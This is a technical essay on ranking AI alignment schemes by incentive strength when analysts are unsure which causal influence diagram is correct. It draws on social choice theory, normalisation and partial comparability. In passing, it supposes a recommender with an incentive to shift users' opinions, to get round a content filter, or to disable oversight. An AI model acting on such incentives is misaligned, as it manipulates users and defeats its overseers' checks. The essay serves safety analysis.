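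The scores under the separate diagrams don't determine the incentive of an agent that is uncertain which diagram is correct. If influencing the variable had no effect on the agent's utility under diagram 2, instead of reducing it, the scores would still be 4 and 0, but the uncertain agent would now have an incentive of 2. No aggregation rule can calculate this incentive from the scores, even if their units are comparable, because the same scores can occur with different incentives.

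Uncertainty can also create an incentive that doesn't exist under either diagram. Suppose a recommender earns 4 points when all its users click on a post, and they all click on sports posts under diagram 1 and music posts under diagram 2. A polarising post would earn 4 points under both diagrams by changing users' opinions, but nothing if opinions couldn't change. When the correct diagram is known, the recommender can earn 4 points without changing anyone's opinion, so its incentive to do so is 0 under both diagrams. When it isn't known and both diagrams are equally likely, a sports or music post earns only 2 points on average, while the polarising post still earns 4, so the incentive to change opinions is 2.

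This casts doubt on weak Pareto, which had looked like the safest of Arrow's conditions. Suppose another scheme leaves an incentive of 1 under both diagrams, whatever the system knows. Weak Pareto ranks the scheme that scored 0 under both diagrams ahead of it, even though that scheme gives an uncertain system a stronger incentive. The condition is safe for agents that know which diagram is correct, and assuming they know may be a reasonable approximation after long training in the real environment.

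If the agent stays uncertain, a team with a shared outcome doesn't need an aggregation rule. The team can calculate each scheme's incentive in the combined diagram, using the agent's credences instead of the team's. But this requires the full models, not just a table of scores. If the hypotheses disagree about the direction of an arrow, the combined diagram would also contain a cycle, so the modeller has to split the variables the arrow connects into earlier and later versions.

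### Mapping diagrams to one detailed model

Rival diagrams often use different variables. One might track individual posts and clicks, while another has only "content mix" and "engagement". Causal abstraction could connect them by mapping both to one detailed model. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024), which is about agents that learn which action gives the most reward, defines abstraction so that each variable in the simple model stands for one or more variables in the detailed one. It judges the map by interventional consistency, which roughly means that acting in the detailed model and then simplifying the result should give the same probabilities as simplifying the action and then carrying it out in the simple model.

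A map can pass this test for its variables without preserving utility. Suppose the detailed model gives 1 point for a click and 5 for a purchase, and the simple model merges the two into "engaged". If a tenth of engaged users buy something, an engaged user is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 points. If half of them do, an engaged user is worth 3 points. The agent's choice of posts may change that proportion, so "engaged" has no fixed value.

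The problem disappears if the map merges only states with the same utility, the agent's options match in both models, and the variable whose path the team cuts corresponds to the same part of the detailed model. The map then preserves the gap in expected utility between any two options. It also gives an exchange rate if the simple diagram uses a different unit, such as cents instead of euros.

However, such a map can't connect two hypotheses that really conflict. Suppose two simple diagrams with the same options and the same utility are both exact abstractions of one detailed model. Each diagram gives every option the same expected utility as the detailed model, so the two diagrams agree about the options and represent the same hypothesis. Conflicting hypotheses need separate detailed models, which can share a unit only if they measure utility by the same variable. Abstraction therefore extends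 the shared-outcome argument to diagrams with different levels of detail, but it doesn't provide a common unit on its own.

Abstractions of causal models need checking. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) objects that formal definitions of abstraction rest on intuitions about which models look like simplified versions of others. It gives an example in which a recognised type of abstraction turns a model that correctly predicts the effects of actions into one that doesn't. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues choose a property and merge the states of a decision model that have the same reasons for fulfilling or violating it. They report that this retains many characteristics of the original model. To compare incentives this way, the analyst would have to choose a property that captures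 the agent's utility.

### Which utilities carry over when the diagram changes

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, asks a closely related question, which is how far a person's utilities should change when their causal beliefs do. For example, someone who learns that a headache pill doesn't work should stop valuing it more when they have a headache. Vassend's condition concerns the extra value of x once y is given:

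u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

Under this condition, once we fix a variable's direct effects, its extra value doesn't depend on anything else except possibly its causes. In Vassend's main example, an antibiotic can relieve a patient's symptoms but also cause an adverse reaction, which a separate risk factor makes more likely. If we already know whether the patient got relief and whether they had a reaction, we learn nothing more about the value of giving the antibiotic from knowing the risk factor.

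Total utility is therefore a sum of local terms, one for each variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct effects. When the diagram changes, only the terms for variables whose direct effects have changed need revision. If researchers discover that the risk factor doesn't cause the adverse reaction, they need to revise only the risk factor's term.

This suggests a way to find an exchange rate, although Vassend doesn't propose it. Suppose two teams separately assign utilities under diagrams that differ only in that one arrow. One team puts 5 points between good and poor health, and the other puts 50. If the term for health should be the same under both diagrams, the second team's unit is a tenth the size of the first's. The teams can then use this rate to compare the terms that differ.

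The suggestion relies on assumptions that rival diagrams may not meet. Vassend assumes that all utilities within a diagram are already on a common scale, and notes that terms obtained separately still need calibrating. The condition also applies only if the diagram includes every shared effect of its variables, and rival diagrams may differ in which effects they include. Vassend leaves uncertainty about the diagram itself to future work. Most importantly, the condition concerns what a person ought to value, whereas an AI system pursues whatever objective its training has given it. If designers write the same reward function into both diagrams, its terms carry over automatically, but then the diagrams already share an outcome.

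### Normalising by range or variance

When nothing fixes the exchange rate, a team could rescale the scores to make them comparable. Moral philosophers face the same problem when someone is unsure which ethical theory is right. For example, it is wrong under average utilitarianism to halve people's average wellbeing to quadruple the population, but wrong under total utilitarianism not to, and it is unclear which wrong would be worse. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) examines methods that make some statistic, such as the range or the variance, equal for every theory.

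Relative utilitarianism adds up range-normalised scores, which here run from 0 for the best scheme under each diagram to 1 for the worst. Variance normalisation subtracts each diagram's average score and divides by its standard deviation. The table applies both methods to the invented scores, with and without an extra scheme, Z, which scores 6, 31 and 9 under the three diagrams. Lower totals are better.

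| Method | Schemes | A | B | C | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A, B, C | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.67 | – | A, B, C |
| Range | A, B, C, Z | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 3.00 | A, C, B, Z |
| Variance | A, B, C | −0.396 | −0.397 | 0.793 | – | B, A, C |
| Variance | A, B, C, Z | −2.52 | −0.48 | −0.71 | 3.71 | A, C, B, Z |

Z never does better than any other scheme, so nobody would choose it, but adding it reverses B and C under both methods. Under diagram 2, Z stretches the range from 3 points to 30, which shrinks B's advantage over C from 0.67 to 0.07, and C overtakes B in the total. The reversal violates independence, but range normalisation satisfies a weaker condition formulated by Baccelli. Under this condition, other schemes may affect the order of two schemes only by changing the range under some diagram, so a new scheme whose scores fell within the existing ranges would not change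 the order.

The ranking also depends on the choice of statistic. With three schemes, A comes first by range, but B narrowly comes first by variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote Sen, who argued in 1970 that the 0-to-1 scale had no special claim to fairness, because one could equally give the worst option 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. Applying that rule to the invented table, where higher totals now mean better schemes, gives B 1.19, A 1.02 and C 0.79.

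Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose choosing by a "principle of equal say", under which theories in which someone has equal credence should have equal influence over that person's decisions. Range normalisation does badly by this standard. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose outcomes range from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. Setting the ranges equal makes one lie as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

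The same thing could easily happen with causal diagrams. Suppose every scheme scores either 0 or 1 under one diagram. Under a second diagram, most schemes score between 0 and 5, but one reckless scheme scores 100. After range normalisation, the difference between 0 and 1 under the first diagram counts for twenty times as much as the difference between 0 and 5 under the second. Variance normalisation reduces this distortion because it takes every score into account. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer it, and it is the only method they can derive from reasonable assumptions under both of their formal versions of equal say.

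Stuart Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, describes work he did with the same three philosophers but is more favourable to the range. He says that they found no method clearly superior in every way, but that the range has surprisingly good formal properties, including that duplicates don't affect it. Variance normalisation lacks this property, with absurd results in the invented table. If a team lists scheme A twice, perhaps because two groups submitted it under different names, A moves ahead of B.

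All of these methods have another problem if the team rescales the scores separately for each decision. With only two schemes to compare, the range under each diagram is the gap between them, so the better scheme gets 0 and the worse one gets 1, however large the gap. The method is then the same as majority comparison, which brings back the cycle among A, B and C. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any statistical method applied in this way produces cycles.

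Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to fix the scale once, using all the options a decision-maker might ever face, weighted by how probable those options seemed before any evidence. Adding Z to the list then changes nothing, because the scale already allows for it. For alignment schemes, though, this would require a probability distribution over schemes that nobody has thought of yet. They accept that their version is much harder to use, but they are looking for a standard of correct choice, which needn't be a practical procedure.

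It is also unclear why diagrams should have equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and this seems at least as strong for causal hypotheses. When the diagrams share a unit and all the schemes score between 0.01 and 0.03 under one of them, the team's choice of scheme hardly matters if that diagram is correct. Normalising would make this small difference count as much as the differences under any other diagram.

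One reason for normalising anyway is to stop a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes from deciding everything. For diagrams this also has a drawback, because if a hypothesis with a credence of 0.1% predicts an extremely strong incentive to disable oversight, a safety team would want that prediction to count. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also distinguish between claiming that two theories really are comparable in a certain way and merely putting incomparable theories on a common scale so that somebody can decide. The second claim is more modest and, for causal diagrams, more plausible, since there is no reason why two different causal structures should produce equally wide ranges of incentives. Normalisation is then a fallback for a team that has nothing better, which should fix its reference schemes in advance so that later proposals can't change the scale.

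### Measuring harm instead

A team could also convert every score into a quantity outside the agent, such as the number of people whose opinions the system changes. That number means the same thing under every diagram. Unlike a shared outcome, it also lets the team compare schemes with different objectives, such as clicks and minutes of viewing.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests a similar idea for moral theories, which is to give one dollar the same value under each theory instead of using range normalisation. The commenter notes that this could go wrong for theories in which money hardly matters, and proposes using a broad basket of resources instead. A worse problem, which the same commenter raises later, is that the less money someone spends on a theory's aims, the more each dollar would achieve by that theory's standards. Giving a dollar the same value under every theory therefore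 lowers that theory's weight, so it gets even less money. Counting affected users avoids this feedback loop because the count doesn't depend on how much the agent values anything.

The drawback is that harm no longer measures incentive. In the earlier example, the polarising post earns 0.45 clicks plus 0.6 times the value of a shifted opinion, and the neutral post earns 0.50 clicks. When the value of a shifted opinion changes, the number of shifted opinions responds quite differently from the incentive.

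| Value of a shifted opinion | Best post | Incentive (path cutting) | Opinions shifted per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 clicks | Polarising | 0.13 | 600 |
| 0.10 clicks | Polarising | 0.01 | 600 |
| 0.08 clicks | Neutral | 0 | 0 |

Harm depends on what the system does, while incentive strength measures how much it gains by doing it. The incentive almost disappears between the first two rows, but the system still shows the polarising post and affects just as many people. A tiny change in the incentive between the last two rows removes the harm.

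Incentive and harm can each occur without the other. A system that changes users' opinions only as a side effect has no incentive to change them, but it harms users just as much. A strong incentive can also cause no harm for a while. Suppose a filter blocks all polarising posts under two different schemes. Neither system changes anyone's opinions, so the schemes look equally safe if we count only present harm, even though only one of the systems would gain clicks by getting round the filter.

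An estimate of expected harm can take this into account by including the chance that the filter fails. But someone estimating that chance will want to know how much the system gains by defeating the filter, so the incentive is still needed as evidence. For deciding which scheme to adopt, expected harm seems the right thing to compare in the end, but the team then needs a model, under every diagram, of how a given incentive leads to behaviour and how that behaviour hurts people, which is much more than a causal influence diagram provides.

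### The sceptic's case

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman as holding that values can never be compared across moral theories, and John Broome as holding that they almost never can. Broome argues that each theory values a change in population in its own unit, and that these units may be unrelated. A sceptic could say the same of diagrams whose utility nodes stand for different things. For example, people may disagree about what a trained system is pursuing, so that it maximises clicks under one diagram and its overseers' approval under another. Facts about clicks don't determine how many clicks are worth one unit of approval.

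The best reply is that this happens less often with diagrams than with moral theories. Moral theories differ on what matters, whereas causal hypotheses usually differ on what causes what. A team can group its diagrams by utility node and take credence-weighted averages within each group. With six diagrams and two possible objectives, it then needs one exchange rate instead of five. The sceptic's objection still applies to that remaining rate, and to set it the team would have to fall back on harm or normalisation.

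The sceptic can also ask where the credences come from. Calculating an expectation requires a probability for every diagram, and there may be no data on, for example, how often users' opinions respond to a new kind of recommender. But a team can often make progress without exact figures. Park and Lee study a learner with a single reward variable and only partial knowledge of the causal graph. Without assigning probabilities to the possible graphs, their algorithm keeps every set of variables that could be the best one to intervene on in at least one of them and discards the rest. The learner then finds out more by trial. Trial and error is less attractive when a mistake could be serious, but the algorithm doesn't need it to discard the first sets.

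Rough credences may also be enough. If the invented scores share a unit, scheme A has the lowest expected score whenever each of the three diagrams has a credence of at least a quarter, so people who disagree within those limits can still agree on A. But for somebody who puts diagram 2 at 80% and the others at 10% each, B has the lowest expected score, at 1.9, compared with 3.6 for A and 3.2 for C.

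The hardest objection to answer is that the choice of unit may determine the result. In the invented table, B overtakes A if the team measures diagram 2 in much smaller units or normalises by variance. A sceptic would conclude that the ranking reflects the analyst's choices more than the schemes' incentives.

That conclusion doesn't follow when the diagrams share an outcome. Measuring diagram 2 in tenths of a click and the others in whole clicks is a mistake the team can correct. When the diagrams don't share an outcome, the sceptic is right that no ranking has a better claim than the others to be correct. But a rough idea of the exchange rate may be enough to choose. In the invented table, A has the lowest total unless a point under diagram 2 is worth more than about 2.3 points under the others. A team that could rule out a rate that high would have a reason to choose A.

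## Ranking schemes when units are known only within bounds

A team that can't find an exact exchange rate between its diagrams may still rule out some rates as absurd. Sen's *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970) pointed out that economists had treated people's welfare as either fully comparable or not comparable at all, although many ordinary judgments fit neither assumption, and developed a continuum of assumptions between the two. His Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), gives the burning of Rome as an example. We can accept that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, without knowing exactly how to convert one person's utility into another's.

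### Agreement among all admissible weights

For alignment schemes, the method first gives each diagram a weight that converts its points into a common unit. The team admits every list of weights that it can't rule out, rather than choosing one. Scheme X then ranks above scheme Y only if X has the lower weighted total on every admitted list. If some lists favour X and others favour Y, the two schemes stay unranked. This partial ranking is still transitive because if X beats Y and Y beats Z on every list, X also beats Z on every list.

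Roberts describes a simple version in which no diagram's weight can be more than k times another's. Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can set the smallest weight to 1 and let every weight lie between 1 and k.

Not every list needs to be tried, because X's advantage over Y is smallest when the diagrams that favour X have weight 1 and those that favour Y have weight k. X therefore ranks above Y exactly when the sum of its leads exceeds k times the sum of its deficits. In the invented table, A leads B by 1 point under diagram 1 and by 6 under diagram 3, but trails by 3 under diagram 2. The other comparisons work the same way, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃.

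| Ranking | Must be above zero for all weights | Smallest value | Holds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | w₁ − 3w₂ + 6w₃ | 7 − 3k | k < 7/3 |
| A above C | 5w₁ − w₂ − w₃ | 5 − 2k | k < 5/2 |
| C above B | −4w₁ − 2w₂ + 7w₃ | 7 − 6k | k < 7/6 |

If the team knows the units within a factor of 2, A is the best scheme, but B and C can't be ranked because their order depends on the weights. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, B totals 21 and C totals 13, but with weights of 2, 2 and 1, B totals 15 and C totals 20.

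When k is 1, the method is the ordinary sum and the order is A, C, B. Once k reaches 7/6, the team can no longer rank C above B. At 7/3 it can no longer rank A above B, and at 5/2 it can no longer rank A above C. As k grows without limit, the method approaches dominance, which ranks a pair only when its order is the same in every diagram, and so ranks no pair in this table.

### What the set of weights needs

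Shrinking the set of weights can add rankings but never removes one, because a scheme with the lower total on every list in the original set also has the lower total on every list in the smaller one. Adding a mixture of two lists already in the set doesn't change the rankings, because a scheme with the lower total on both lists has the lower total on any mixture of them. The set can therefore always be made convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

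In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) proves a result in the other direction for options that can be combined in lotteries. Suppose a rule satisfies Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives and continuity, doesn't rank all options equally, and never changes the order of two options when both are mixed with the same third option. The rule must then rank options by agreement across a single convex set of weights. The largest possible set gives Pareto dominance.

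When neither of two sets contains the other, the number of exchange rates the team knows is a poor guide to how many pairs of schemes it can rank. If the team knows only that diagrams 2 and 3 share a unit, A beats B whatever diagram 1's unit is, because A's 6-point lead under diagram 3 outweighs its 3-point deficit under diagram 2, and diagram 1 also favours A. If the team knows only that diagrams 1 and 2 share a unit, it can't rank any pair.

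Sen published a one-page correction to the original paper, *Interpersonal Comparison and Partial Comparability* (1972). The inequalities for the invented table depend only on arithmetic.

### Where the bounds could come from

Diagrams that share an outcome also share a unit, so the bounds on the remaining units can be looser. Suppose diagrams 1 and 2 measure incentives in clicks and diagram 3 measures them in units of an overseer's approval, each worth r clicks. The totals are 5 + 3r for A, 3 + 9r for B and 9 + 2r for C. A has the lowest total whenever r is between ⅓ and 4, a twelvefold range. A rough estimate of how much harm each kind of incentive does might be enough to place r in that range.

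In other cases, data could supply the bound. Suppose diagram 2 merges clicks (1 point) and purchases (5 points) into "engaged", as in the earlier example, and the other diagrams don't. If a fraction f of engaged users buy something, each engaged user is worth 1 + 4f points. A beats B if this value is below 7/3, which means that fewer than a third of engaged users buy something. A beats C if the value is below 4, so A also beats C whenever it beats B.

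That calculation assumes that f is the same under every scheme. Suppose f can range from 10% to 30%, so that an engaged user is worth between 1.4 and 2.2 points. If A raises f to 30% and B keeps it at 10%, their totals are 12.8 and 12.4, and B comes out ahead. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, extended the theory by letting a person's relative importance vary between social states, so that people who feel more strongly about a choice have a larger say in it. A diagram's weight could instead vary between schemes because its unit has no fixed value, and the bounds then have to be tighter to support the same ranking.

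Uncertainty about probabilities reduces how much uncertainty about exchange rates the ranking can tolerate. If the team wants to minimise expected incentive strength, each diagram's weight is its exchange rate multiplied by its credence. If the team knows both the rates and the credences within a factor of 1.5, it knows the weights within a factor of 2.25. This is just below 7/3, so A is still best. But if it knows each only within a factor of 2, it knows the weights only within a factor of 4, and no pair can be ranked.

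The scores may also be uncertain. *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2013) represents this uncertainty by a set of utility functions, any of which might be the right one. If A's score under diagram 2 could be anything from 3 to 5, A beats B only when k is below 7/4 and beats C only when k is below 5/3, so knowing the units within a factor of 2 is no longer enough.

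### When people dispute the bounds

Suppose one analyst accepts a k of 2 and another insists on 3. If the team uses only rankings that both analysts accept, it has to use 3 and cannot rank any pair. The most doubtful member can therefore block every recommendation, much like a member of a Gibbard oligarchy. If the team keeps only the weights that both analysts consider possible, it can choose A, but it then relies on the more confident analyst.

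Analysts may also be tempted to choose bounds that give the answer they want. Fine (1996), in *Reconciling interpersonal comparability and the intensity of preference for the utility sum rule*, shows that restricting the utilities that individuals may have makes the sum more decisive. So a team that wants A to win has a reason to call k = 2 reasonable. It seems better to publish the thresholds of 7/3 and 5/2, so that readers with different views about the units can apply their own bounds.

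A dispute about how cautious to be is different from a dispute about units. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) study partial rankings for cases such as pandemic policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. They argue that a complete ranking is often too much to require, and derive a criterion that uses a set of evaluation functions. For unwanted incentives, the corresponding functions rise at least as fast at high scores as at low ones.

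If the units are known exactly and only the function is in dispute, we can compare two schemes for all such functions at once by looking at their worst scores, then the sums of their two worst scores, then their totals. These are 4, 7 and 8 for A, 6, 9 and 11 for C, and 9, 11 and 12 for B. A has the lowest figure each time and B the highest, so everyone agrees on the order A, C, B, however cautious they are. In this table, doubt about units affects the ranking more than disagreement about caution does.

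### Comparing gaps without measuring them

Sometimes a team can tell which of two gaps is larger but can't put bounds on either. Christoph Jansen, Georg Schollmeyer and Thomas Augustin have studied decisions based on such information. Their "preference system" consists of a ranking of outcomes and a ranking of the gaps between them. Both rankings can be incomplete. One way to use the system is to prefer an option only if its expected score is better for every set of numbers that fits both rankings. This resembles Sen's method, except that the team starts from comparisons of gaps instead of limits on weights. For alignment schemes, each outcome would be a scheme's incentive strength under one diagram.

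Suppose the three diagrams are equally probable. A leads B under diagrams 1 and 3, so the team can rank A above B by judging that A's lead under diagram 3 is larger than its deficit under diagram 2. To rank A against C, the team has to compare A's lead under diagram 1 with the sum of its deficits under diagrams 2 and 3, because the lead is larger than either deficit alone but might be smaller than the two combined.

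Roberts describes the same difficulty with three people and shows how another option can resolve it. Under diagram 1, scheme B lies between A and C and splits A's lead over C into two steps. The step from A to B is as large as A's deficit under diagram 2, and the step from B to C is larger than A's deficit under diagram 3. A's lead is therefore larger than both deficits combined, so A beats C.

B and C stay unranked even if the team can order all the gaps in the table. The scores below keep all the gaps in the same order as the original table.

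| | Scheme A | Scheme B | Scheme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Diagram 2 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Diagram 3 | 3 | 17 | 2 |

The totals are now 16 for A, 20 for B and 27 for C, which puts B ahead of C, whereas C was ahead in the original table. So ordering the gaps leads to the same conclusion as knowing the units to within a factor of 2.

Using B to help compare A with C conflicts with a strict reading of independence, on which only gaps between A and C should count. Roberts proves that if the ranking must also be complete, the only rules that satisfy this reading, the Pareto condition and non-dictatorship are those that add up the scores of two individuals with equal weight and ignore everyone else.

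If the team has no information about gaps, it can still compare how the diagrams order the schemes. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, compared three algorithms for training neural networks on eight tasks, using both speed and final performance. When one algorithm was faster on a task and another performed better, they left the pair unranked. They then measured how typical each of the eight partial rankings was, rather than combining them. The most typical scored 0.65, and the least typical, from a small language model trained on *War and Peace*, scored 0.29. A safety team could use a similar analysis to find which diagram orders the schemes unusually. The team shouldn't discard a diagram just for being unusual, because it may be the one that predicts a dangerous incentive.

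### Choosing without a complete ranking

A team that has to adopt one scheme only needs to know which is best. With a k of 2, A beats both B and C, so the order of B and C doesn't matter unless A becomes unavailable. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) similarly argues that crude comparisons of welfare are enough to decide some public policy questions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Pivato also reports arguments by Sen and others that a complete ranking may be neither possible nor appropriate when people's values conflict.

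Sometimes no scheme ranks above all the others. If k is 2.4, A beats C, but B can't be ranked against either. The team can discard C and look for evidence that would narrow the bounds on the exchange rate between diagram 2 and the others, since that rate determines whether A or B is better.

The team also needs a rule for when to replace its current scheme. If it switches to any new scheme that isn't ranked below the current one, it could move from A to B and then from B to C, even though it ranks C below A. Switching only to schemes that rank higher prevents this, but then whichever of A and B the team adopts first will stay in place.

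Requiring a complete ranking also has drawbacks. Danan proves that if individuals' utilities may be indeterminate, the only complete rule that satisfies Pareto indifference, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the condition about mixing options is one that ranks everything equally. He suggests a two-stage process. If all the weights agree on how two options compare, the decision-maker adopts that ranking. Otherwise, the decision-maker judges each option by its least favourable weighted average. With a k of 2, this process would rank C above B.

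That fallback makes sense if the weights express how much each diagram should count. It works less well if they stand for unknown units, because the weights in an average must add up to 1 and unknown units don't have to. If the team instead fixes diagram 3's weight at 1 and lets the others vary, with no weight more than twice another, the highest possible totals are 13 for A, 15 for B and 20 for C. B now ranks above C, although the team knows no more about the units than before.

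Roberts prefers to put probabilities on the possible units and rank two options only when most of the probability favours one of them. For example, suppose each diagram's weight is equally likely to be 1 or 2, independently of the others. C beats B in five of the eight combinations, which is hardly decisive. If the weights are 1 or 3 instead, A no longer beats B or C in every combination, but it beats C in seven of the eight and B in six, with one tie. A team could reasonably adopt A on that basis, particularly since A trails B by only two points, 14 to 16, in its worst combination.

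## A parallel case: choosing between scientific theories

The closest precedent for using Sen's remedy on causal diagrams is a debate about how scientists choose between rival theories. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, argued that scientists share five criteria for judging theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists may weight these criteria differently, so two reasonable scientists with the same evidence can prefer different theories. Kuhn concluded that there is no single correct algorithm for the choice.

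### Criteria as voters

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats each criterion as a voter and each theory as a candidate. Each criterion gives a ranking, such as from simplest to most complex or from most to least accurate, and a rule has to combine these rankings into one. Okasha argues that Arrow's conditions are as reasonable here as they are for voting, so no acceptable rule exists for three or more theories. Kuhn concluded almost the opposite, that there are too many acceptable rules.

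Okasha considers some simpler ways to avoid Arrow's result before turning to Sen. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two theories, and Kuhn's own examples, such as oxygen against phlogiston, tend to involve only two. But climate scientists compare many models, and a correlation between x and y has at least three candidate explanations: x causes y, y causes x, or something else causes both. A strict empiricist might rank theories by accuracy and use the other criteria only to break ties. But data contain errors, so a theory that fits every data point also fits the errors.

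Sen's remedy requires numbers, and the type of scale they have depends on the criterion. Okasha thinks scientists can at best rank theories by fruitfulness. In linear regression, the usual measure of fit, the sum of squared errors, has a ratio scale if the predicted quantity is, say, a length. The number of adjustable parameters in a statistical model has an absolute scale, on which any change to the numbers would lose information. If every criterion had an absolute scale, no permitted change to the numbers could affect a comparison between criteria. "This theory is less accurate than that one is simple" would then be meaningful in the technical sense, although Okasha grants that there may be no point in asserting it.

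### Prior probability times likelihood

Okasha's first example is Bayesian. A theory's prior probability, P(T), is how probable it was before the evidence E came in, and its likelihood, P(E | T), is how probable that evidence would be if the theory were true. The Bayesian rule ranks theories by

P(T) × P(E | T).

Suppose two theories have priors of 0.6 and 0.4 and likelihoods of 0.10 and 0.20. The products are 0.06 and 0.08, so the second theory wins. If the second theory's likelihood were 0.12, its product would be 0.048 and the first theory would win, although each criterion would still rank the theories in the same order. The rule therefore uses information that Arrow excluded. It also satisfies weak Pareto, non-dictatorship and Sen's version of independence.

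The Bayesian rule doesn't apply to every possible table of numbers, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the priors of rival theories can't add up to more than 1. Okasha proves that this restriction isn't what avoids the impossibility. Suppose some rule for numbers between 0 and 1 used only their order and met Arrow's other conditions. Anyone could then use an increasing function to map the numbers in any table into that range, and apply the rule. The mapping preserves the order, so this would give a rule for all tables, which Arrow's theorem excludes. To meet the restriction on priors, a second step divides them by their total so that they add up to 1.

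Okasha classifies the Bayesian rule as assuming absolute scales with full comparability. Probabilities do have such scales, but the rule doesn't require them, because multiplying all the priors or all the likelihoods by 10 leaves its ranking of theories unchanged. The rule is therefore one of the weighted products that Weymark and Tsui derived for separate ratio scales. Their theorem does not fix the weights, but probability theory sets both to 1, because the prior times the likelihood, divided by P(E), is the theory's probability given the evidence. Zeros are not a problem here either, because a theory with a likelihood of zero drops to the bottom, as it should if the evidence rules it out. Among the alignment schemes, a single zero moved one to the top.

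### Fit against the number of parameters

The second example comes from statistical model selection, which looks for the relationship between two variables in noisy data. The candidates are families of curves, such as y = aˣ, with one adjustable parameter, y = a + bx, with two, and y = a + bx + cx², with three. The statistician finds the best-fitting curve in each family, the one with the highest likelihood L. The Akaike criterion then ranks the families by

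log L − k,

where k is the number of parameters and the logarithm is natural. Higher scores are better. The table uses invented likelihoods, and its last column shows what happens if someone switches to base-10 logarithms but still subtracts k.

| Family | k | log L | Akaike score | Base-10 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | −107 | −108 | −47.5 |
| Straight line | 2 | −104 | −106 | −47.2 |
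| Parabola | 3 | −102 | −105 | −47.3 |

Okasha again assumes absolute scales with full comparability, but this rule needs only comparable units. Adding 50 to every log-likelihood doesn't change the ranking, but changing the size of the units can. With natural logarithms, an extra parameter improves a model's score only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than e, or about 2.72. Base-10 logarithms raise that factor to 10, and the straight line then ranks above the parabola.

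With 100 data points, that change gives the same ranking as the Bayesian information criterion, a respectable rival, even though it looks like a slip. The Bayesian criterion subtracts (k/2) × log n, where n is the number of data points, so when n is 100 it also requires each parameter to multiply the likelihood by 10. Richer information therefore makes many rules possible but doesn't determine which one to use. Okasha accepts this and says that avoiding Arrow's problem may lead straight to Kuhn's, unless some further argument singles out one rule.

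The usual argument for Akaike's rule is that it corrects for overfitting. The best curve in a family fits the data used to find it better than it will fit new data, and in large samples the expected difference in log-likelihood is about one per parameter. The rule therefore subtracts k, the number of parameters. Simplicity and fit can be traded off at a definite rate because both help to predict new data, just as a prior and a likelihood both bear on whether a theory is true. In each example a shared outcome justifies the comparison, much as clicks do when diagrams agree that a recommender is maximising them.

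### How often scientists have the numbers

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, accepts the impossibility result but doubts that scientists usually have the information Sen's remedy needs. Counting parameters works only for statistical models. In the 1940s, biologists disagreed about whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count.

Stegenga adds that even where numbers exist, they can be a matter of convention, since one could measure fit by the fourth powers of the errors instead of their squares. This choice can change which curve fits better. Suppose one curve misses four data points by 2 each, another misses one point by 3, and both hit the rest. The second curve fits better by the sum of squares (9 against 16), but the first fits better by the sum of fourth powers (64 against 81).

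Stegenga also asks what role Kuhn's criteria play in the Bayesian example. If the criteria, such as simplicity and scope, determine a theory's prior, scientists need a rule for combining them, and Arrow's conditions apply to that rule. If the prior replaces the criteria, Okasha has abandoned the original problem.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replies that there is little real disagreement, because he claimed only that the remedy works in some cases. He was interested in choices that involve several criteria, whether or not those criteria are Kuhn's. He corrects Stegenga's claim that criteria must share a scale to be comparable. Separate ratio scales are enough if no score is negative, because a scientist can still compare a 10% loss of scope with a 15% gain in accuracy. He also separates the question of how to measure fit from the question of which changes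 of scale a given measure permits.

In the remaining cases, one criterion has a ratio scale and another gives only an order. Stegenga knew of no work on such mixtures, and Okasha points him to papers by Khmelnitskaya, one of them written with Weymark. But Khmelnitskaya's theorem raises the same problem here as it did for mixed causal models, because without comparability between the groups of criteria, one group decides everything. Stegenga therefore seems right that the remedy is rarely available for the large disputes that interested Kuhn.

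### Criteria that cannot change their rankings

Another objection is that Arrow's theorem never threatened theory choice. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, makes this case with a small model called Toy Science. It contains nine possible worlds, three at the corners (u, v and w) of an equilateral triangle and two along each side. The distance between two worlds represents how much they differ. A theory is the set of worlds it allows, and a body of data is also a set of worlds. A theory's misfit is the shortest distance between any of its worlds and any of the data's. Its complexity is that of the simplest world it allows.

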